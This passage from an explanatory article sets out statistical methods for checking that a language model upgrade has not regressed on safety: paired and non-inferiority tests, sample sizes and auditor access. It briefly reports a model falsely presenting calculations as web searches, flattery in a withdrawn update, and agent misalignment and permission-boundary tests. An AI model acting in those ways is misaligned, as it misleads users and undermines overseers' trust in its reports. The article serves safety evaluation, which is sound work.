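*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes a release procedure built on such tolerances. The developer improves the new version using one set of prompts, stops changing it, and then tests it once on a separate set. If it fails, the old version stays in service. If the developer kept adjusting the model and retesting it on the same prompts, a bad version would eventually pass by luck. In one simulation, 100 candidates were all slightly too unsafe, and the developer released any that passed a test with a 5% error rate. At least one was released 97.5% of the time. A developer who repairs a failed version therefore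 needs new prompts to test it again.

The developer should also keep the scoring rule and the exact version of the judge constant. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to language models that graded essays. It could not show that any updated judge graded equivalently to the one it replaced, and in four cases a standard measure of agreement clearly changed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) advises companies that build products on another firm's model to keep a fixed set of tests, including past failures, and rerun it whenever the model version changes.

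The choice of prompts also depends on what the developer wants to know. Difficult prompts show how a model behaves at its worst, but they are a poor guide to how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method OpenAI developed to estimate this frequency. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after release.

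For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, this method's simulated conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. Difficult prompts of the kind OpenAI used for GPT-5.5 Instant were right 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. The comparison covers only a few categories of disallowed content. The simulated conversations also looked far less like tests than conventional test transcripts did. A detector classified at least 98.9% of the conventional transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of the simulated ones.

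The method can still be badly wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would falsely present calculations as web searches in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. A developer needs both kinds of prompt, with a separate tolerance for each.

### How many prompts each category needs

A formula that Connor published in 1987 gives the number of prompts for a paired test:

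n = (z_α√ψ + z_β√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

Here ψ is the share of prompts whose result changes in either direction, and δ is the net loss. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the loss, z_β is 0.84. If 15% of prompts change and the net loss is 5 points,

n = (1.96 × √0.15 + 0.84 × √0.1475)² / 0.0025 ≈ 470

The requirement applies to each category, and it rises steeply for smaller losses:

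| Net loss | 10% of prompts change | 15% change | 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 76 | 115 | 233 |
| 5 points | 310 | 470 | 940 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 2,940 | 5,880 |

In the running example, results changed on 12 of the 60 self-harm prompts, for a net loss of 13.3 points. Detecting a loss of that size reliably would take about 86 prompts, so the developer was somewhat lucky to get a significant result. With 60 prompts and the same share of changes, the smallest loss the developer could reliably detect is about 16 points.

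Small test sets are even worse at detecting small regressions. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a paired test on 60 agent tasks would detect a change affecting 5% of tasks, all in one direction, only 7.9% of the time. The test would need 157 tasks to detect that change 80% of the time, and Connor's formula gives 155.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that three of five common sample-size calculators lead to half the correct number of test items if the user applies a textbook adjustment for pairing. In one example, the adjustment gave 515 items when the comparison needed 1,028.

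The formula also assumes the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of one request provide less information than ten different requests. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which describes automated release checks for a small language model, counts each family of related items once.

### What repeated runs can add

Running each prompt many times averages out the randomness in the replies, but it can't make up for a shortage of prompts because it leaves uncertain whether those chosen represent their category. A thousand runs of 12 prompts on eating disorders would give a precise result for those 12 prompts, but the model might respond differently to others on the subject.

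Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both sources of uncertainty in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, using 99 programming problems and running each of 16 models five times on each problem. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for a typical model's score by at most 14%, and by at most 23% for the model that varied most. About 80% of the problems gave the same result on all five runs, so there was little noise for repetition to remove.

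Repetition helps more when a tester compares two models on the same items, because differences in item difficulty largely cancel out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that, on a test of 164 programming problems, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to reach significance if the results are unpaired. Pairing the results item by item reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

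For two versions, the variance of the estimated change in a category is roughly

(V + W/R) / n

where V is how much the true change varies from prompt to prompt, W is the noise in a single run of both versions, and R is the number of runs. Suppose V and W are equal in the 470-prompt example. Five runs would reduce the requirement to about 280 prompts, but no number of runs would bring it below about 235.

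Zhou, Wen and colleagues recommend doing two or three runs in a pilot to estimate the noise, then spending most of the remaining budget on new items. The best balance between repeated runs and new items depends on their relative cost. On their test, five runs per problem made the best use of money if a new problem cost about as much as 88 runs, which could easily be true of prompts that clinicians have to write and check. If no more prompts are available, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) suggests varying the wording of existing ones before repeating them unchanged.

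### Testing ten categories at once

The developer in the running example found p = 0.039 for self-harm. If it tested ten categories, it would usually guard against false alarms with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The threshold would then be 0.005, and the self-harm result would no longer be significant. Even a split of 11 losses to 1 gain would not be significant, with p = 0.006. To keep 80% power at this threshold, the developer would need about 800 prompts per category instead of 470.

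False-discovery control is less strict than Bonferroni when several categories have changed. Suppose the five smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.039, and the rest are above 0.2. Bonferroni flags only the first. False-discovery control at 5% compares the five with rising limits of 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so it flags the first four. About one flag in 20 may be false, but the method finds more of the real changes. It is the better choice if missing a regression is worse than investigating a false alarm.

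It would not make the self-harm result significant, though. If self-harm is the only category with a small p-value, its limit is 0.005 under both methods.

A better approach is to use the first test only as a screen. The developer then repeats the test on new prompts for every category that got worse with an uncorrected p below 0.05. If none of ten independent categories had changed, the screen would falsely flag a decline in at most 22% of releases, and each false alarm would require one extra test. For self-harm, about 90 new prompts would give an 80% chance of confirming a loss as large as the one first measured. The developer should plan for more, because a screen tends to pick out losses that chance has exaggerated.

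### Making the developer show that a loss is small

All these tests start by assuming that nothing has changed, so a developer with too few prompts will usually find no regression. Non-inferiority testing instead assumes that the loss exceeds the tolerance, and the new version passes only if the data make that unlikely. Medical researchers use the method to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one.

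If d is the observed change and SE its standard error, the new version passes when

d − 1.645 × SE ≥ −tolerance

Suppose 3 of 60 prompts got worse and 3 got better. The net change is zero, and an ordinary test gives p = 1. But the standard error is 4.1 points, so the true loss could be as large as 6.7 points, and the new version fails a non-inferiority test with a tolerance of 5 points. If OpenAI's extremism set had only 53 prompts, even identical results on every prompt could not have ruled out a loss of 5.5 points. Under a non-inferiority test, OpenAI could not have called the two versions comparable on so little evidence unless its tolerance was larger than 5.5 points.

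Zhang, Wu and Qian compared the two approaches in a simulation with 32 categories, one of which had fallen by 2.2 points when the tolerance was 2. A rule that released the new version unless there was statistically significant harm let it through 99.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the non-inferiority test. An excess of 0.2 points would hardly matter in practice, but the first rule can also miss large losses. With a true loss of 20 points, a tolerance of 5 and a standard error of 10, it releases the model 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority test.

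Testing many categories does not require a Bonferroni correction here, because the new version has to pass in all of them. The test can release a harmful version only if it wrongly passes the category that got worse, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other categories there are. Applying the correction to a rule that looks for significant harm makes the rule more likely to miss it. In the same simulation, that rule released the bad version 92.7% of the time with one category and 99.7% with 32.

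### Would such a test block most releases?

With tests of the present size, a check that requires developers to rule out a regression would probably reject some versions that are no worse than their predecessors. Li and colleagues published intervals for nine pairs of successive versions on their 40 agent scenarios. If a developer had to rule out a rise of more than 5 points in the misalignment rate, only the newer Claude Opus, MiniMax and Gemini Pro models would have passed. Of the six that would have failed, Grok and GPT had clearly got worse. The other four, including two whose misalignment rates had fallen, would have failed for lack of data.

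A safe version is less likely to pass the check when it must pass in more categories. Suppose a new version is as safe as the old one, 15% of prompts change result at random, and the tolerance is 5 points. With 370 prompts per category, the version has an 80% chance of passing in any one category but only an 11% chance of passing in ten independent categories. The developer would need about 800 prompts per category for an 80% chance of passing all ten. If the new version were 2 points better in every category, about 410 would be enough.

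Running that many prompts should not delay a large company much. Running ten categories of 800 prompts five times on each of the two versions produces 80,000 replies. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations for their study. Writing thousands of distinct prompts and checking the judge's verdicts takes more effort, but much of that work carries over to later releases if the prompts stay private.

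Experiments with automatic release rules give mixed evidence. Zhang, Wu and Qian tested their procedure on small programs that recognise handwritten digits, and it rejected every candidate, even in a series where average accuracy had improved. They had only 35 to 37 examples per digit and used a very cautious statistical bound. In its general form, that bound allows for an error of about 41 points with 36 examples, so the candidates had almost no chance of passing. *TAME* (2026) had a language model propose edits to a prompt, using tests chosen because their categories conflict. Of 100 proposals, 66 raised the average while lowering at least one category by more than 5 points. Requiring a gain of at least one standard error in the average cut the number of accepted edits by two thirds, but the final improvement was almost the same (3.4 points instead of 3.7), so many of the rejected edits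 had evidently been worth little.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes release checks on more than 20 internal builds of an application over four weeks. The checks stopped a build that cited its sources badly, and no approved build later had to be withdrawn. This shows that automated checks can keep up with frequent releases, but it provides little evidence about the stricter kind of test.

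Human checking can also stop early when the answer is clear. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) have a judge model assess every prompt, then ask a person to label prompts one at a time. Each label corrects the judge's estimate of the change. Labelling stops once the evidence shows that the new version is better, worse or within the tolerance. The chance of a wrong decision stays below a chosen limit no matter when labelling stops. People still have to check some prompts on which the judge is confident. A common sampling rule that rarely selected such prompts needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, because one confident mistake could have changed the estimate greatly. Zhou, Xie and Liu tested the method on factual questions, so it is unknown how many labels it would save on safety judgements.

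Failing a non-inferiority test also does not have to stop a release. The developer could collect more data, send requests in the failed category to the old version, or release the model with an added safeguard and test the two together. The developer could also accept the loss openly, as OpenAI did for gore and sexual content, but under the test it would still have to state how large a loss it was accepting.

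Losses within the tolerance can still add up, however. With a tolerance of 5 points, five releases in a row could each lose 4 points and pass, for a total loss of 20. The developer should therefore also compare each new version with the same earlier version, to catch a slow decline like the one in OpenAI's scores on sexual content involving minors.

### From categories to single prompts

A category that passes can still contain prompts that got worse, so the developer next looks at individual prompts. Running 1,000 prompts 50 times on each version would take 100,000 replies. Running each prompt five times on each version, and then the 100 that look worst another 50 times, would take 20,000 but will miss many small declines. The second stage should use only the new runs, to avoid regression to the mean.

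False-discovery control suits this stage because a false alarm only means reading some extra replies. Xu and Wu allowed 5% of their flags to be false. A safety tester could reasonably allow 20%, so that about 10 of every 50 flagged prompts would be false alarms. Like Xu and Wu, the tester should report inconclusive prompts separately from those shown to be stable.

People then read the replies to the flagged prompts and to a random sample of the rest, without knowing which version wrote each reply. Reading 59 randomly chosen pairs gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once if it affects 5% of replies. This step can also reveal faults that the scoring rules do not cover, such as the flattery in the withdrawn GPT-4o update. The readers need the authority to delay a release if they find such faults.

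### The conflict with short tests

Using large test sets conflicts with a recent effort to make safety tests shorter. An adaptive test uses item response theory to choose each item based on the model's earlier results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items could estimate a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard, at 97% to 99% lower cost. The error was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of their eight tests.

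The adaptive test picks the item with the most information about the model's trait level:

information = a²P(1 − P)

A prompt provides the most information when the model has a 50% chance of passing it. One that the model should pass 98% of the time provides about a thirteenth as much as an equally discriminating prompt at 50%, so a test that selects prompts for their information will rarely include it. But a failure on such a prompt may be the regression a safety tester wants to find.

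In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) cut the resources needed to run six safety tests by 80% to 99.9%. Before choosing items for their fixed short tests, they discarded any on which about 99% or more of models got the same result. They judged the short tests by whether they ranked models in nearly the same order as the full ones. That standard is sensible for a leaderboard, but it can miss a regression because a new version can keep its rank while getting worse on self-harm.

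Choosing prompts at random doesn't solve this either. In the running example, ten random prompts from the 1,000 would include no self-harm prompts 54% of the time and include one of the 10 lost prompts less than 10% of the time.

A developer can combine the two kinds of test by using them for different purposes. During training, it could run a short adaptive test on every checkpoint to catch broad changes, and add 50 different prompts from the full set each time, so that it would have tried all 1,000 once after 20 checkpoints. Before release, it would use the short test to estimate the new version's general level of safety, and the full set for each category to check whether results there were worse than that level would suggest. A good result on the short test alone should never be enough for a release. The developer should also leave the adaptively chosen items out of a category's pass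 rate, because they are not a fair sample of the category.

### Saturated tests and rare failures

Safety tests tend to become saturated, meaning most models pass nearly everything. On one set of 1,000 prompts that Spagliardi and colleagues used, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%. For this reason, OpenAI replaced its standard tests with harder ones built around cases its existing models handled badly.

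Harder prompts leave more room to see a change, but a developer should also keep at least some easy prompts that the model has always answered safely. A confirmed failure by the new version on one of these deserves attention even though it barely moves the score.

Rare failures need a different approach because ordinary tests can easily miss them. If a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

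A percentage tolerance makes little sense for the most serious harms, such as practical help with a biological weapon. The developer should search for these failures using expert attackers and unusually risky conversations, and investigate every confirmed case. If it knows how much it oversampled risky conversations, it can correct for this when estimating the failure rate in real use.

### Conversations and agents

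The replies in a long conversation provide less evidence than the same number of independent replies, because one bad reply often leads to another. If a test has 100 conversations with 10 replies each, and results within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 replies provide only about as much evidence as 180 independent ones. The developer should count each conversation, or each whole scenario, as one item.

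Simulated users make pairing less effective. In OpenAI's tests for users in distress, each conversation develops in response to the model's replies, which is realistic but means the two versions soon face different messages. A developer could add a second test that gives both versions the same saved conversation, ending at a dangerous moment, and compares their next replies.

Tests of agents usually have few scenarios because each needs its own files, tools and tasks. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their permissions, uses 45 scenarios per comparison. The smallest difference it can reliably detect is about 18.5 percentage points if 10 scenarios change result, and 42.4 points if all 45 do. Claude Opus 4.7 had no misaligned runs on the 40 scenarios of Li and colleagues, but the 95% upper limit on the share of scenarios where it would fail is still 8.8%.

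With so few scenarios, a developer usually cannot rule out a small loss, so it should report the interval and not conclude that there was "no regression". *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing fairness, has a similar rule in its software, which labels any category with fewer than 25 pairs of prompts "insufficient sample" and gives an interval without a significance test.

### What outside auditors need

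An outside auditor could repeat much of this procedure, provided it can identify and access both versions. Each result should be recorded against a dated version that the company will not alter.

The auditor also needs access to the old version for some time after the new one replaces it. Companies retire models on published schedules, and once a model is retired, nobody outside the company can rerun a comparison. Xu and Wu published every response from their study so that others can apply a different scoring rule after OpenAI withdraws the models. Stored responses are only a partial substitute for access, because they cannot show how the old model would have answered a new prompt.

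Published comparisons would be much easier to check if they included the results for each prompt. Even four counts per category would be a large improvement: the number of prompts that both versions passed, that only the old one passed, that only the new one passed, and that both failed. Anyone could then run a McNemar test or a non-inferiority test. Publishing the prompts would let later models train on them, but a company could release the results under code numbers and let a trusted outsider inspect the prompts in private.

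Outsiders rarely have access to real conversations from current users. Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of chats with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. In 64% of cases, it correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, better than chance but well below what OpenAI achieved with its own data. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when the method used recent private conversations. A newer public collection that included long conversations and agent tasks would give auditors a better starting point.
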